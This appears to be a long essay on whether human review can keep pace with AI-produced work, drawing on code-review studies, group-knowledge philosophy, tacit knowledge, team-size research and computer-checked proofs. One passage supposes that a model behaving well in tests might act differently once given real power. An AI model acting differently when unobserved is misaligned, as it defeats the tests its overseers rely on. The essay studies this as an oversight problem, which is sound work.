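Data from open-source projects is closer to Woodruff's original claim. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) covers 77,949 pull requests merged into 261 repositories, the online stores where projects keep their code. About 62 per cent of approvals came without comment, and that share had risen by 8.5 percentage points in the same repositories since 2022. Changes of more than 1,000 lines got a quarter as much attention per line as medium-sized ones. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, but 509 approvals came too soon for anyone to have read the code. Reviewsaur sells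 a tool that quizzes reviewers on what they approve, so it has a commercial interest in these findings.

Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, gives a reason for caution about attributing this to AI agents. Awan followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same thing happened to 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity, so Awan concluded that the change was part of a broader trend. AI may still have contributed, since the second group may have been using AI tools in less visible ways, or had less time because of AI-written code elsewhere.

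### Did reviewers still understand the code?

Reviewers can approve a change correctly and learn very little from it. Houck (2026) argues in *What are code reviews even for?* that teams also use reviews to share knowledge, spread an understanding of the design and teach junior engineers. If so, a company that only counted bugs might not notice if its reviews stopped serving these purposes. The article is from a newsletter by DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity.

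The evidence on understanding is mixed. When Newman and colleagues asked developers whether code review had become less valuable for maintaining an understanding of the codebase, 43 per cent agreed and 38 per cent disagreed. Clear majorities said that reviewing now felt less like mentoring (62 per cent against 19) and that they concentrated more on design and purpose than on details (71 against 14). The focus on design and purpose could help understanding, because a reviewer who isn't correcting variable names has more time to ask how the parts fit together.

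But reviewers used to be able to ask the author to explain a change. In the same survey, 49 per cent said that authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, and 26 per cent said less often. Descriptions of pull requests had improved, and Awan found that they were 76.8 per cent longer after agents arrived, presumably because agents write many of them. A long description doesn't help much if neither it nor the person who submitted the code can answer the reviewer's question. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners and use the term "reviewability debt" for the work reviewers have to take on when generated code arrives without its reasons, its tests or anyone who takes responsibility for it.

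Programmers used to have to think each change through to write it, so a reviewer could start from their reasoning. When an agent writes the code and the person submitting it hasn't read it, the reviewer has to think the change through from scratch, which takes longer than checking someone else's reasoning.

This is worse when faulty code looks plausible. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51 per cent of developers said it was difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking agent-written code, and 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up. One of Newman's interviewees described an AI-written fix that solved the original problem but would have broken the way people view their email almost all of the time, which nobody noticed until the change had gone in. The same interviews include a team that had several interdependent pull requests in progress at once. Each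 might have passed a careful review on its own, but nobody could know what would happen when they were combined.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Only 26 per cent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, though many of the others may have been fairly confident. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, according to 45 per cent. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and would benefit if companies believed that their reviewers were overwhelmed.

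### What happened when firms added reviewers

The Harvard estimates imply that many firms added reviewing time, mostly by moving it from coding, since coding labour fell, review labour rose and total employment stayed about the same. Bug reports didn't increase, so the extra reviewing may well have protected quality. Approval times still rose, though they might have risen further without the extra reviewing.

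In Newman's survey, 31 per cent of respondents had used or seen their organisation use "more people or hours" for code review. Respondents could choose the two most helpful strategies they had come across, and 11 per cent of all respondents chose this one, or about a third of those who had come across it. The share was about two-thirds for asking authors to review their own changes before submitting them, and slightly higher for giving reviewers more context on what the author intended.

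This suggests that sending reviewers less work, and explaining it better, helps more than adding reviewers. But the evidence is only opinion, and the question didn't separate more people from more hours. When the same developers ranked ways of managing their own attention, spending more time on review tied for first with being selective about what to read. They may have found extra time more useful than extra people, as one would expect if new reviewers first have to learn the code.

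Chen and Stratton found that 82.8 per cent of reviews were by people who already knew the code. Woodruff concludes from this that a company can't clear a review backlog by hiring, because the number of people who understand each part of the system limits how much it can review. That conclusion is too strong, because the figure describes how firms choose reviewers now, and new staff do eventually get to know the code. But Zhou and Mockus found that new developers can take several months to a year to reach a steady rate of work, so hiring in response to a backlog mostly helps with the next year's backlog.

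Firms could also spread reviews more evenly among their existing staff. In a typical repository in Reviewsaur's data, one person gave 40 per cent of the approvals, and the amount of code passing through the busiest reviewer had risen by 47 per cent since 2022. That person probably understands the system best. Giving some of their reviews to colleagues would shorten the queue and help those colleagues learn, but the colleagues might miss faults that only the expert would have seen.

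In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, half of the developers reported requiring additional human review for high-risk changes. Meta let AI and fixed rules approve low-risk changes without a human reader. It had to reverse those changes only a third as often as others, but it had selected them for being safe, so the lower rate doesn't show that AI could replace human reviewers in general.

None of these studies compares firms that hired reviewers with similar firms that didn't. On the available evidence, extra reviewing seems to have helped firms handle more code at about the same quality, but more slowly.

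### Finding flaws and fixing them

Security shows more clearly which parts of the work people can divide. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a model that is unusually good at hacking so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their software. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its AI has found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that had gone to maintainers, the people who look after each program. Infosecurity Magazine reported the count in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026).

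So only about 4 per cent of these flaws were marked as fixed. The true share may be higher, because some of the reports were probably recent and maintainers may have repaired flaws without anyone updating the ledger. They may also have decided that some weren't worth repairing. Even so, far more flaws had clearly been found than fixed.

Whoever finds a security flaw only has to show one way of getting in, and many copies of a model can look for different flaws at the same time. A maintainer then has to confirm the report, work out the cause, and change the code without breaking anything that depends on it. This sequence needn't be long for a single flaw, and maintainers of different programs can work simultaneously, but each program may have only a few people who know it well enough to fix it. If two maintainers receive 100 reports, and each report takes one of them two days, they will need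 100 working days, however many people or models did the searching. A third maintainer would cut that to about 67 days, once they had learned the code.

Torvalds thought finding a bug was harder than understanding it. AI seems to have reversed that for security flaws. Some of the 100 reports may also have a common cause, so one change to the program would resolve several of them. Somebody has to read those reports together to notice this, which is less likely if the project gives each one to a different person.

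## Can a group understand what none of its members understands?

Physicists regularly publish results that none of them could have obtained or fully checked alone. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a three-and-a-half-page paper by 99 authors that measured how readily high-energy light produces charmed particles, a short-lived kind of matter. According to William Bugg, one of the 99, making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and about 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. They split into five groups to analyse it, looked through more than two million pictures and found 47 charmed events. One group spent about 60 person-years on about a third of the data. If the other groups worked at the same rate, the measurement took around 280 person-years.

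Many of the authors would not have known where a given number in the article came from. None of them was a theorist, so none could have revised the theory if the result had required it. Bugg expected another group to have a better technique within three years. A physicist who lived long enough to do all the work alone would have finished centuries after that.

Epistemic dependence means relying on other people's reasons for a belief because you can't assess them yourself. Hardwig argues that this is usually rational. There is too much evidence for one person to examine in a lifetime, and assessing some of it takes training or talent they may never have. Someone who insisted on checking everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who trusted the right experts.

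He sets out the structure of a joint result like this:

- A knows m.
- B knows n.
- C knows that A knows m, and that if m is true, so is o.
- D knows that B knows n and that C knows o, and that n and o together imply p.
- E knows that D knows p.

None of the five has all the evidence for p. Hardwig thinks we must either accept that D and E can know p secondhand, perhaps without fully understanding it, or say that the five know p as a community although no individual does. He leaves the choice to the reader.

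Both sides of the argument about oversight can use this example. A and B can work at the same time, but C needs A's result, D needs B's and C's, and E needs D's. The longest chain has four steps, and another thousand people wouldn't shorten it. On the other hand, C and D share the work of integration, since each needs to know only one connection. But somebody has to know each connection. If D didn't realise that n and o imply p, the group would have n and o in its files but not p.

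### How large collaborations work

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina spent years observing experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), she compared them with molecular biology laboratories, where individual biologists mostly had their own projects and got the credit for them. She concluded that in the physics collaborations, the largest of which had up to 2,000 members, the knowledge came from the experiment as a whole and could not be attributed to any individual.

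The physicists did this by talking constantly, in working groups, status reports and corridor conversations. Her study supports the view that very large groups can produce reliable knowledge, but it also shows that they spend a lot of time keeping members informed. The physicists also had years to do this, since a big physics experiment can take a decade or more to plan and build.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave another reason why a community can do better than its members in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Suppose ten chemists want to find the structure of a molecule. One method has a 60 per cent chance of working and another has a 30 per cent chance, and five people are enough to give either method its full chance. If each chemist sensibly picks the more promising method, the community has a 60 per cent chance of success. If five work on each, and one failure doesn't make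 the other more likely, the chance that both methods fail is 28 per cent (0.4 × 0.7), so the community's chance of success rises to 72 per cent. It does better even though half of its members are using the method everybody agrees is worse.

Kitcher pointed out that ambition can help to spread researchers across different methods. If ten people use the better method and share a 60 per cent chance of getting the credit, each has a 6 per cent chance. Anyone with more than a 6 per cent chance of succeeding alone with the other method then has a selfish reason to switch. A laboratory that wants to explain a model's strange behaviour could instead assign people to work on unpopular explanations.

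### The dispute over group understanding

All of this concerns knowing that something is true. Understanding is harder to divide among people, because it isn't obvious how a group could grasp a connection that none of its members grasps.

The simplest account is that a group understands something if most of its members do. Boyd (2019), in *Group Understanding*, objects with the example of two historians, one of whom attributes the fall of Rome to barbarian invasions and the other to corruption. If each cause would have been enough on its own, both historians partly understand why Rome fell, but they would disagree if asked for a joint explanation. Two reviewers with different explanations of a model's misbehaviour could be in the same position.

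On Boyd's preferred account, a group can understand something that none of its members understands. The members have to hold the relevant claims and reasons between them, and rely on one another in pursuit of a common goal that they know they couldn't reach alone. Large groups can do this through smaller teams that rely on one another, so not everybody has to deal with everybody else.

Boyd gives the example of two garages with equally skilled mechanics, each specialising in one part of the car. At the first garage the mechanics trust and talk to one another, and at the second they do neither. A car comes in with an odd noise caused by the brakes and wheel alignment together. Either garage would get rid of the noise, but only the first could tell the owner what had caused it.

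The main objection is that the group only produces the understanding, and some individual ends up possessing it. Boyd replies that no mechanic at the first garage understands the whole car, so if anyone possesses that understanding, it must be the group. This seems reasonable for the car as a whole but less so for the noise, because whoever tells the owner how the two faults combined presumably understands that connection, even if they couldn't repair the brakes.

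*Collective Understanding* (Delarivière, 2020) treats understanding as a set of abilities, which avoids the question of grasping. Someone who understands a subject can explain it in different words, apply it to a practical problem, recover from mistakes and say what would have happened if things had been different. Memorised answers aren't enough, because they don't cover new questions.

A group can have such abilities without understanding anything as a group. If randomly chosen people took turns answering questions on a single exam paper, some answers would be excellent because an expert wrote them, but the paper wouldn't read like the work of one mind. At the other extreme is an imaginary planet on which each inhabitant plays the part of one neuron in an expert's brain. Delarivière argues that if the planet as a whole could do everything the expert can, we would have the same reasons to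 say it understood as we have for the expert, although its inhabitants might know nothing about the subject.

The philosopher Robert Rupert has objected to claims like this on grounds of simplicity. If we can fully explain what a group does by what its members think and do, a group mind adds nothing. Delarivière answers that some explanations in terms of members would be hopelessly complicated, like explaining a person's beliefs neuron by neuron. In those cases it is more useful to treat the group as a single thinker. But he acknowledges that he hasn't shown that any real group qualifies. The planet example shows that group understanding is conceivable, but not that a laboratory could organise it any time soon.

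*Understanding phenomena* (Malfatti, 2022) gives a more realistic case. A school's science teachers privately deny that people are changing the climate. For a school event, they study the accepted theory and commit themselves as a group to answering pupils' questions from it. Malfatti thinks a person has to endorse a theory to understand the world through it, so no individual teacher understands climate change, but the group does because it has committed itself to the theory on good evidence.

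Even if this is right, it helps little with a system too big for one person to understand. Every teacher in the example can follow the theory and reason with it. The group makes up for their lack of belief in the theory, but not for any connection they have all missed.

Khalifa and Goldberg (2025), in *Do Scientific Communities Understand?*, argue that we don't need the idea of group understanding for whole disciplines, though they take no position on laboratories or small teams. In their view, saying that neuroscientists as a community understand how hunger affects aggression is a loose way of saying that at least one neuroscientist understands it, partly thanks to the others, and has communicated it in the way the field expects. By this standard, astronomers understood planetary orbits in 1543, when Copernicus published his theory, although few of them accepted it. That sounds odd, and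 the standard would be a poor one for a safety decision. A laboratory would not be ready to release a model if one junior researcher had correctly explained the model's behaviour but nobody with any authority believed them.

Ludwig makes a related point in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* When a group solves a problem that no member could have solved alone, several people brought about the solution, and we needn't suppose that the group is itself a thinker. According to Sprevak (2022), in *Commentary on 'Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge'*, K. Brad Wray argues that because scientific teams generally trace malpractice to an individual, perhaps the credit for knowledge belongs to individuals too. This argument is weaker, because tracing blame to one person doesn't show that credit belongs to one person. A mechanic who leaves a bolt loose can be to blame for an air crash,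 even though no mechanic could have built the aircraft alone.

The dispute matters less for oversight than it might seem. If a group of reviewers can reliably explain a model and predict what it will do in new cases, the model's developer has what it needs, whether the understanding is attributed to the group or to its members. A laboratory could test the group by asking for predictions and then running the model.

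Oversight need not be slow even if one person has to understand the result. Khalifa and Goldberg mention a paragraph in a review article on hunger and aggression that draws on 12 publications with 67 co-authors in total. A neuroscientist could probably understand it in a few minutes, but whoever wrote it first had to work out how the 12 results fitted together. The serial argument is strongest where nobody has yet done this synthesis.

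### Skills that written instructions leave out

A paragraph like that can pass on a finding, but not necessarily the skill that produced it. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but can't fully put into words. Collins (1974) gives the example of algebra in *The TEA Set*. A teacher can spend a week on the rules for solving equations, such as "change side, change sign", but pupils also have to know that x means the same in chalk as in ink, and when it may stand for a different number. No teacher sets aside a week for this, and nobody could list all such rules.

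Collins, a sociologist, studied laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The laser was a good case for studying how knowledge spreads, because anybody could tell whether a copy worked. The parts were fairly cheap, and someone who had built a laser of the simpler type could build another in a few days.

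Nobody in the study built a working laser from written sources alone. The successful builders had all been in contact, for example through visits or phone calls, with someone who had already made one work. Contact with a well-informed person who hadn't built one was not enough, and even contact with a successful builder sometimes failed. Scientists couldn't tell whether they had learned what they needed until they switched the laser on.

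Secrecy may explain some of this, since scientists sometimes held back details from competitors. But it can't explain all of it. People who were trying to help also left things out, because they didn't always know which features of their own lasers mattered.

A later case suggests how long this can delay people. Physicists in Russia had measured the quality factor of sapphire, a measure of how long a crystal keeps ringing once it is set vibrating. According to *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), about 20 years passed before anyone in the West matched the result, partly because of missing tacit knowledge. A team in Glasgow managed it after working side by side with a member of the Russian group. One trick was to grease the thread holding up the crystal, which the visitor did by running it across the bridge of his nose. Collins suggested that scientific papers should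 report how hard a measurement was to get right, so that others would know how long to persist. Reviewers of AI models could also report how hard their tests were to get right.

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins compares science to learning a language or a culture. Taber (2013), reviewing one of Collins's books, mentions that laboratories sometimes can't pass on craft knowledge without exchanging staff.

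If a skill spreads only when people work together, the number of people who already have it limits how fast a team can grow. Suppose a laboratory has five people who are good at finding hidden misbehaviour in models, and each can train two newcomers in three months. Even if every newcomer succeeded, the laboratory would have 15 skilled people after three months and 45 after six. This is fast enough to prepare for next year's models, but it would not help with a review that has to finish in six weeks.

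The limit also weakens as a technique matures. By the time Collins published his study, two or three companies were selling TEA lasers, and their customers didn't need to know how to build one. Similarly, once someone turns a difficult test for AI models into a reliable program, many more people can run it. Tacit knowledge slows people down most with the newest methods, which are the ones they are most likely to need for a surprising new model.

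### More to learn and bigger teams

The economist Benjamin Jones argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything. People can respond by studying for longer or by specialising more narrowly, and narrow specialists need bigger teams. Jones found all three trends in US patents from the last quarter of the 20th century. Each decade, inventors' average age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years, their chance of switching fields between patents fell by about 6 per cent, and the average team grew by about 17 per cent.

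Fields that built on more earlier knowledge had more specialised inventors and larger teams, but inventors' age at their first patent hardly differed between fields. Jones attributes this to people learning a smaller part of a demanding field instead of studying for longer. If reviewers of AI systems do the same, new reviewers might become useful quickly however complicated the systems get. But each would understand a smaller share of the system, and more of the work would shift to whoever combines their findings.

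These trends have other possible causes. Team sizes may have grown because travel and phone calls became cheaper, or because companies became more willing to name people on patents. First patents may come later because people stay in education longer for unrelated reasons. The cross-field pattern is better evidence for Jones because it is harder to explain in these ways.

Larger teams also seem to do a different kind of work. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They used a measure of whether a work replaces what came before it or builds on it:

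disruption = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only its references. The score is 1 if all of these works cite the paper but none of its references, and negative if every work that cites the paper also cites its references.

As team size increased from 1 to 50, disruptiveness fell by about 70 percentiles for papers, about 30 for patents and about 50 for software. Most of the difference remained when Wu and colleagues followed the same people across smaller and larger teams, so it wasn't mainly due to unconventional people preferring to work alone.

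Large teams may score lower on originality for reasons other than their size. Some tests of established ideas need many people. In 2016, about 1,000 scientists announced the first detection of gravitational waves, which confirmed a prediction Einstein had made a century earlier. A small team could not have done it. Large teams may also list more references, which lowers their papers' scores by giving later authors more chances to cite one of those references.

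New ideas can also become harder to notice as a field grows. Johan Chu and James Evans studied 90 million papers in 241 subjects for *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021). As the number of papers published each year in a subject grew, citations became more concentrated on papers that were already famous, as happened in electrical and electronic engineering.

| Papers published a year | Citations going to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations going to the top 1% of papers |
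|---|---|---|
| about 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% |
| about 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% |
| about 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% |

The list of most-cited papers also became more stable. The correlation between one year's ranking of the top 50 and the next year's was about 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year, and about 0.74 in a field with 100,000. Chu and Evans suggest that people who can't keep up with new papers fall back on work that everybody knows, so a new idea seldom gets enough attention to catch on.

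The study can't establish that size was the cause, because a field may also settle down once it has found good ideas, and growing fields differ from small ones in many other ways. Citations are also a crude guide to what scientists think. But the explanation is plausible, and it would apply to a laboratory where hundreds of reviewers file findings every week. The reviewers might all finish on time, and the most important finding might still go unread.

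### How much reviewers should talk to one another

More communication can make a group settle on an answer too early. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed how in computer models published in 2007 and 2010. Each simulated scientist chooses between an established treatment that works half the time and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. They test whichever they currently believe is better, then use their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to to revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If everybody gives up on the new treatment, nobody tests it again, so the group can never find out that it was better.

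Groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results agreed fastest, but they were more likely to agree on the wrong treatment. Groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist saw the results of only two neighbours, took longer but were right more often. When everybody is connected, a few unlucky results reach everybody at once and can lead them all to abandon the better treatment. In a ring, somebody is more likely to keep testing it long enough to find out that the results were a fluke.

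Zollman's real-life example was research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the early 1980s and were right. If fewer researchers had heard about the 1954 study, some might have kept looking for bacteria.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They ran the same kind of model with a wider range of assumptions and found that extra communication did harm only when the problem was hard, meaning that there were few scientists, each test produced little data, and the treatments were almost equally good. Otherwise, fully connected groups were about as reliable as sparse ones, and faster.

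The size of the difference matters because a small one will often produce misleading results. If the new treatment works 50.1 per cent of the time and a scientist tries it on 1,000 patients, it will help fewer than 500 of them in about 46 per cent of such tests. If it works 55 per cent of the time, fewer than one test in a thousand will be misleading in this way, and the scientists can safely share all their results with everyone.

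Some questions about AI models resemble the easy case, because a reviewer can run a test a million times. Others are harder. For example, there may be no direct test of whether a model that behaves well in tests would behave differently once it had real power. For such questions, a laboratory might keep two teams apart for a few weeks before they compare notes. This would lengthen the review only by the amount that the time apart exceeded what one combined team would have needed. The models of scientists leave out a lot that would matter in practice, since the scientists in them are honest, never run out of money and never think of a third treatment.

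### When a group can rely on what nobody fully knows

A group can make a sound decision from knowledge divided among its members if they can test whether their trust in one another is justified, they share standards for judging evidence, and some of them connect the parts.

Hardwig observes that a non-expert can hardly ever judge an expert's argument, and so has to ask whether the expert is biased or covering for colleagues. Other experts needn't worry about this as much, because they can examine the argument. An executive deciding whether to release a model can therefore ask a second specialist about the first one's work, but then has to trust the second specialist too.

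The scientists looking for gravitational waves tested themselves more directly. In September 2010 a few members of the collaboration secretly added a fake signal to its data. Hundreds of their colleagues found the signal, analysed it and drafted a paper announcing a discovery, before the organisers told them in March 2011 that it was fake. They had passed the test, showing that a large group could pick out a faint signal although no member had checked every step. This took six months, and when a real signal arrived in September 2015, the collaboration took five months to announce it. The scientists may not have been in much of a hurry, because nobody was waiting for their results to get permission to build a better detector.

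Shared standards helped physicists when a measurement went wrong. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration, a team of well over 100 physicists, reported that particles called neutrinos seemed to have travelled from Switzerland to Italy slightly faster than light. Nearly all physicists, including many on the team, doubted the result because it contradicted a century of evidence for relativity. The team asked others to look for a mistake, and in February 2012 it reported a badly connected fibre-optic cable. Physicists could tell that something was probably wrong without understanding the whole experiment. People who review AI models have no theory nearly as good as relativity to help them recognise when a reassuring result is too good to be true.

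A finding also has to reach someone who can see what it means for the rest. The philosopher Alexander Bird has argued that the scientific community knows a published result even if everyone has forgotten it, as long as somebody could look it up. *Group Knowledge and Epistemic Defeat* (Carter 2015) discusses Jennifer Lackey's criticisms of this view, one of which concerns the connection between knowledge and action. A forgotten result doesn't affect what anyone does, so a warning in a file that nobody opens can't make a release decision safer, whether or not it counts as group knowledge.

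The people who connect the parts don't have to be able to do every specialist's job. Collins had never done gravitational-wave physics, but he had learned to talk about it by spending time with physicists who did, whom he had studied for more than 30 years. He and one of the physicists each wrote answers to seven questions about the field, and nine researchers in the field tried to tell which answers were the physicist's. Seven weren't sure, and the other two chose Collins, as Nature reported in 2006. Someone who wanted to connect several specialisms in AI oversight might not need decades for each, but would have to start well before there was a model to oversee.

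## What do computer-checked and AI-found proofs show about checking without understanding?

In most fields, people who check a result come to understand it a little along the way. Mathematicians can now separate checking from understanding almost completely. They write a proof in an exact language, and a program called a proof assistant accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean is the best known of these programs. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) defines a formal proof as one in which every logical inference has been checked, all the way back to the axioms of mathematics. Nobody has to understand why a theorem is true for Lean to accept its proof, and once Lean does, the theorem is true unless Lean has a fault or somebody typed in a different statement from the one they meant.

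People can also check a proof by hand without understanding it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that as a new graduate student in 1985 he spent many hours on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition, but Fortnow had none. He only really understood the result years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

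### Understanding as the aim

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, Thurston (1994) argued that mathematicians are trying to produce human understanding, and that theorems are a poor measure of it. His example was the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a huge computer calculation, and many mathematicians were unhappy. Thurston thought most of them accepted the theorem but wanted to know why it was true, which the calculation didn't show.

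Thurston also gave rough figures for how fast understanding spreads. Within a subfield, one person can often explain a major new proof to another in minutes, while a group needs an hour's talk and someone reading the paper alone needs hours or days. Outside the subfield it takes far longer. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain parts of one proof to topologists in two minutes, but other specialists needed an hour's lecture before they could start to follow. Seminars working through his notes reported spending three weeks on the details of a single section. So the time people need seems to depend at least as much on the background they share with the author as on how hard the proof is.

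*Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, by the two mathematicians Thurston was answering, objected that his mathematical ability was extraordinary and that he should be careful about generalising from his own experience. Other people may need written details that he could do without.

Thurston trusted experts' judgment of a proof's main ideas more than line-by-line checking. He cited Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which specialists believed long before anyone could check the details. But the proof had a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor did not get around until September 1994. The experts were right that the approach would work, but any who thought the 1993 proof was already complete were wrong.

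### When experts had to do the checking

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson finished a proof in 1998, consisting of hundreds of pages of text and a lot of computer code. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to 12 referees. After about four years, the referees reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but could not certify all the calculations. The editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The full proof did not appear until 2006.

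In January 2003 Hales announced a project to check his whole proof of the Kepler conjecture by computer. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) describes how a 2009 conference in Hanoi turned the project into a large international collaboration. The team finished in August 2014, and 22 people signed the paper. An ordinary computer can check the main statement in about five hours, but this excludes three further claims that need heavier computation.

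The formal proof took much longer than the refereeing, but it established the result with certainty, whereas the referees stopped because they were exhausted. More referees might have got further, but each would have had to trust the others' reports on the parts they hadn't read. Lean-style checking removes the need for that trust.

Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, about how to recognise a three-dimensional sphere, posed a different challenge because it was short and left many steps to the reader. Perelman posted it in three papers, 68 pages in total, between November 2002 and July 2003. The papers also proved a much broader conjecture of Thurston's. Three pairs of mathematicians worked out the details: Bruce Kleiner and John Lott, John Morgan and Gang Tian, and Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu. They released their full accounts between May and July 2006, and the shortest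 was nearly 200 pages long.

Three pairs each took about three years and finished within weeks of one another. Having three pairs made people more confident in the result but apparently didn't produce it any sooner. Although this looks like evidence of a serial limit, each pair worked through most of the argument on its own. Nobody tried giving each of the six people a sixth of it, so we can't tell from this case how long that would have taken.

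Experts may also study a proof closely and still not settle whether it is correct. In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted about 500 pages that he said proved the abc conjecture, a claim about how the prime factors of two numbers constrain those of their sum. In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent five days in Kyoto discussing the proof with him. They concluded that one crucial step did not follow, and Mochizuki answered that they had misunderstood it. A journal he edited published the papers in 2021, but most specialists outside his circle remained unconvinced.

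Ten more reviewers would probably have added more opinions without settling the dispute. A proof assistant could in principle settle it, but someone would first have to write the disputed step in a form the software accepts, which requires understanding the step.

### How strangers can divide a proof

People who formalise a large proof usually begin with a blueprint, a document in ordinary mathematical language that splits the argument into small lemmas, or intermediate results. It includes a chart with an arrow from each lemma to those that use it, and colours show which lemmas are already stated in Lean and which are proved. A volunteer can pick an unproved lemma and start working on it.

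People can prove the lemmas in the chart in parallel, even though each depends on others. Once somebody has stated lemma A exactly, a second person can prove that B follows from A before anyone has proved A, because Lean lets them mark A as unfinished and carry on. A long chain of logical steps therefore need not take a long time. The serial part is writing the plan, and rewriting it when a lemma turns out to be false.

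In December 2020 Scholze asked volunteers to check a theorem of his that he wasn't completely sure about. A group led by Johan Commelin verified the critical part in about six months and the whole theorem by July 2022. Scholze said that while looking for the proof, he couldn't keep all the objects in it in mind at once. Commelin found that, with the proof assistant Lean keeping track of the current goal, he could formalise the argument while seeing only a step or two ahead. So a proof assistant can let people get past the limits of working memory, at least for checking. Scholze also understood better what made his proof work, because he had to simplify it to answer the volunteers' questions.

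*The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes what is probably the most ambitious attempt to divide mathematical work among strangers. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, launched the project in September 2024. Participants tried to determine which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws imply which others. For example, x·y = y·x does not imply (x·y)·z = x·(y·z), as rock, paper, scissors shows. Let x·y be the winner when x plays y. The order of the two players makes no difference, but (rock·paper)·scissors is scissors and rock·(paper·scissors) is rock.

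There are 22,028,942 such questions. Volunteers coordinated on an online forum, and each tried to settle some of them by hand or with automated provers. Every finished result carried a tag so that software could track the state of the whole project. Because Lean checked each contribution, nobody needed to know whether a contributor was a professor or a hobbyist.

They went very fast at first, and after 17 days only 826 questions were left. The last of these took until April 2025, so fewer than one question in 25,000 took up over nine-tenths of the project's six and a half months. Some of that time went on formalising arguments that people had already found. Adding volunteers had worked well on the easy questions, but the hard ones couldn't be settled until somebody had a new idea.

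By the end, the participants had a complete and reliable table of answers, and those who worked on the hardest questions had invented several new constructions. The paper has more than 30 authors. But automated provers had produced many of the proofs, and the participants understood only parts of the result. Nobody could have taken in all of it, since just reading the answers at one a second would take more than eight months without sleep.

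### A counterexample that anyone could check

In 2026, AI began to supply proofs and counterexamples that nobody had thought of, so people could start with a certified answer but no explanation of it.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns formulas that turn one set of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It said that if, near every point, different inputs give different outputs, then the whole process must be reversible. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample with three variables that came from work by Anthropic's Claude Fable. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed it in the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and note that others posted a Lean check the same day.

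Checking it doesn't require a proof assistant. The three formulas fit on three lines, and anyone can confirm that the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0), so the input can't be recovered from the output. The other condition is that a quantity called the Jacobian determinant must be constant, and a short calculation shows that it equals −2 everywhere.

None of this explains where the formulas came from. Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), dated the day after the announcement, points out that about 1,300 coefficients have to cancel, far more than anyone could arrange by adjusting the formulas. Other mathematicians had already found a geometric explanation, and Tao rewrote it to leave as few unexplained coincidences as possible.

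The construction starts by multiplying a linear expression L by a quadratic one, Q, to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can be L, with the product of the other two as Q, so three inputs give the same output. If L and Q share no root, their roots stay distinct under small changes, so the multiplication is reversible nearby. This is nearly a counterexample, but these pairs of L and Q form a curved space with too many dimensions, and the conjecture is about ordinary flat space. One particular slice through the curved space turns out to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could verify this with a calculation but had no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it.

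Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen took another approach in *Jacobian Conjecture* and found simple properties that account for which terms appear in the formulas, but not for their coefficients. People checked the counterexample within hours and explained most of it within about a day, though a small part remained unexplained. It is more surprising that they explained so much so quickly than that they checked it quickly, although it surely helped that the counterexample was three lines long.

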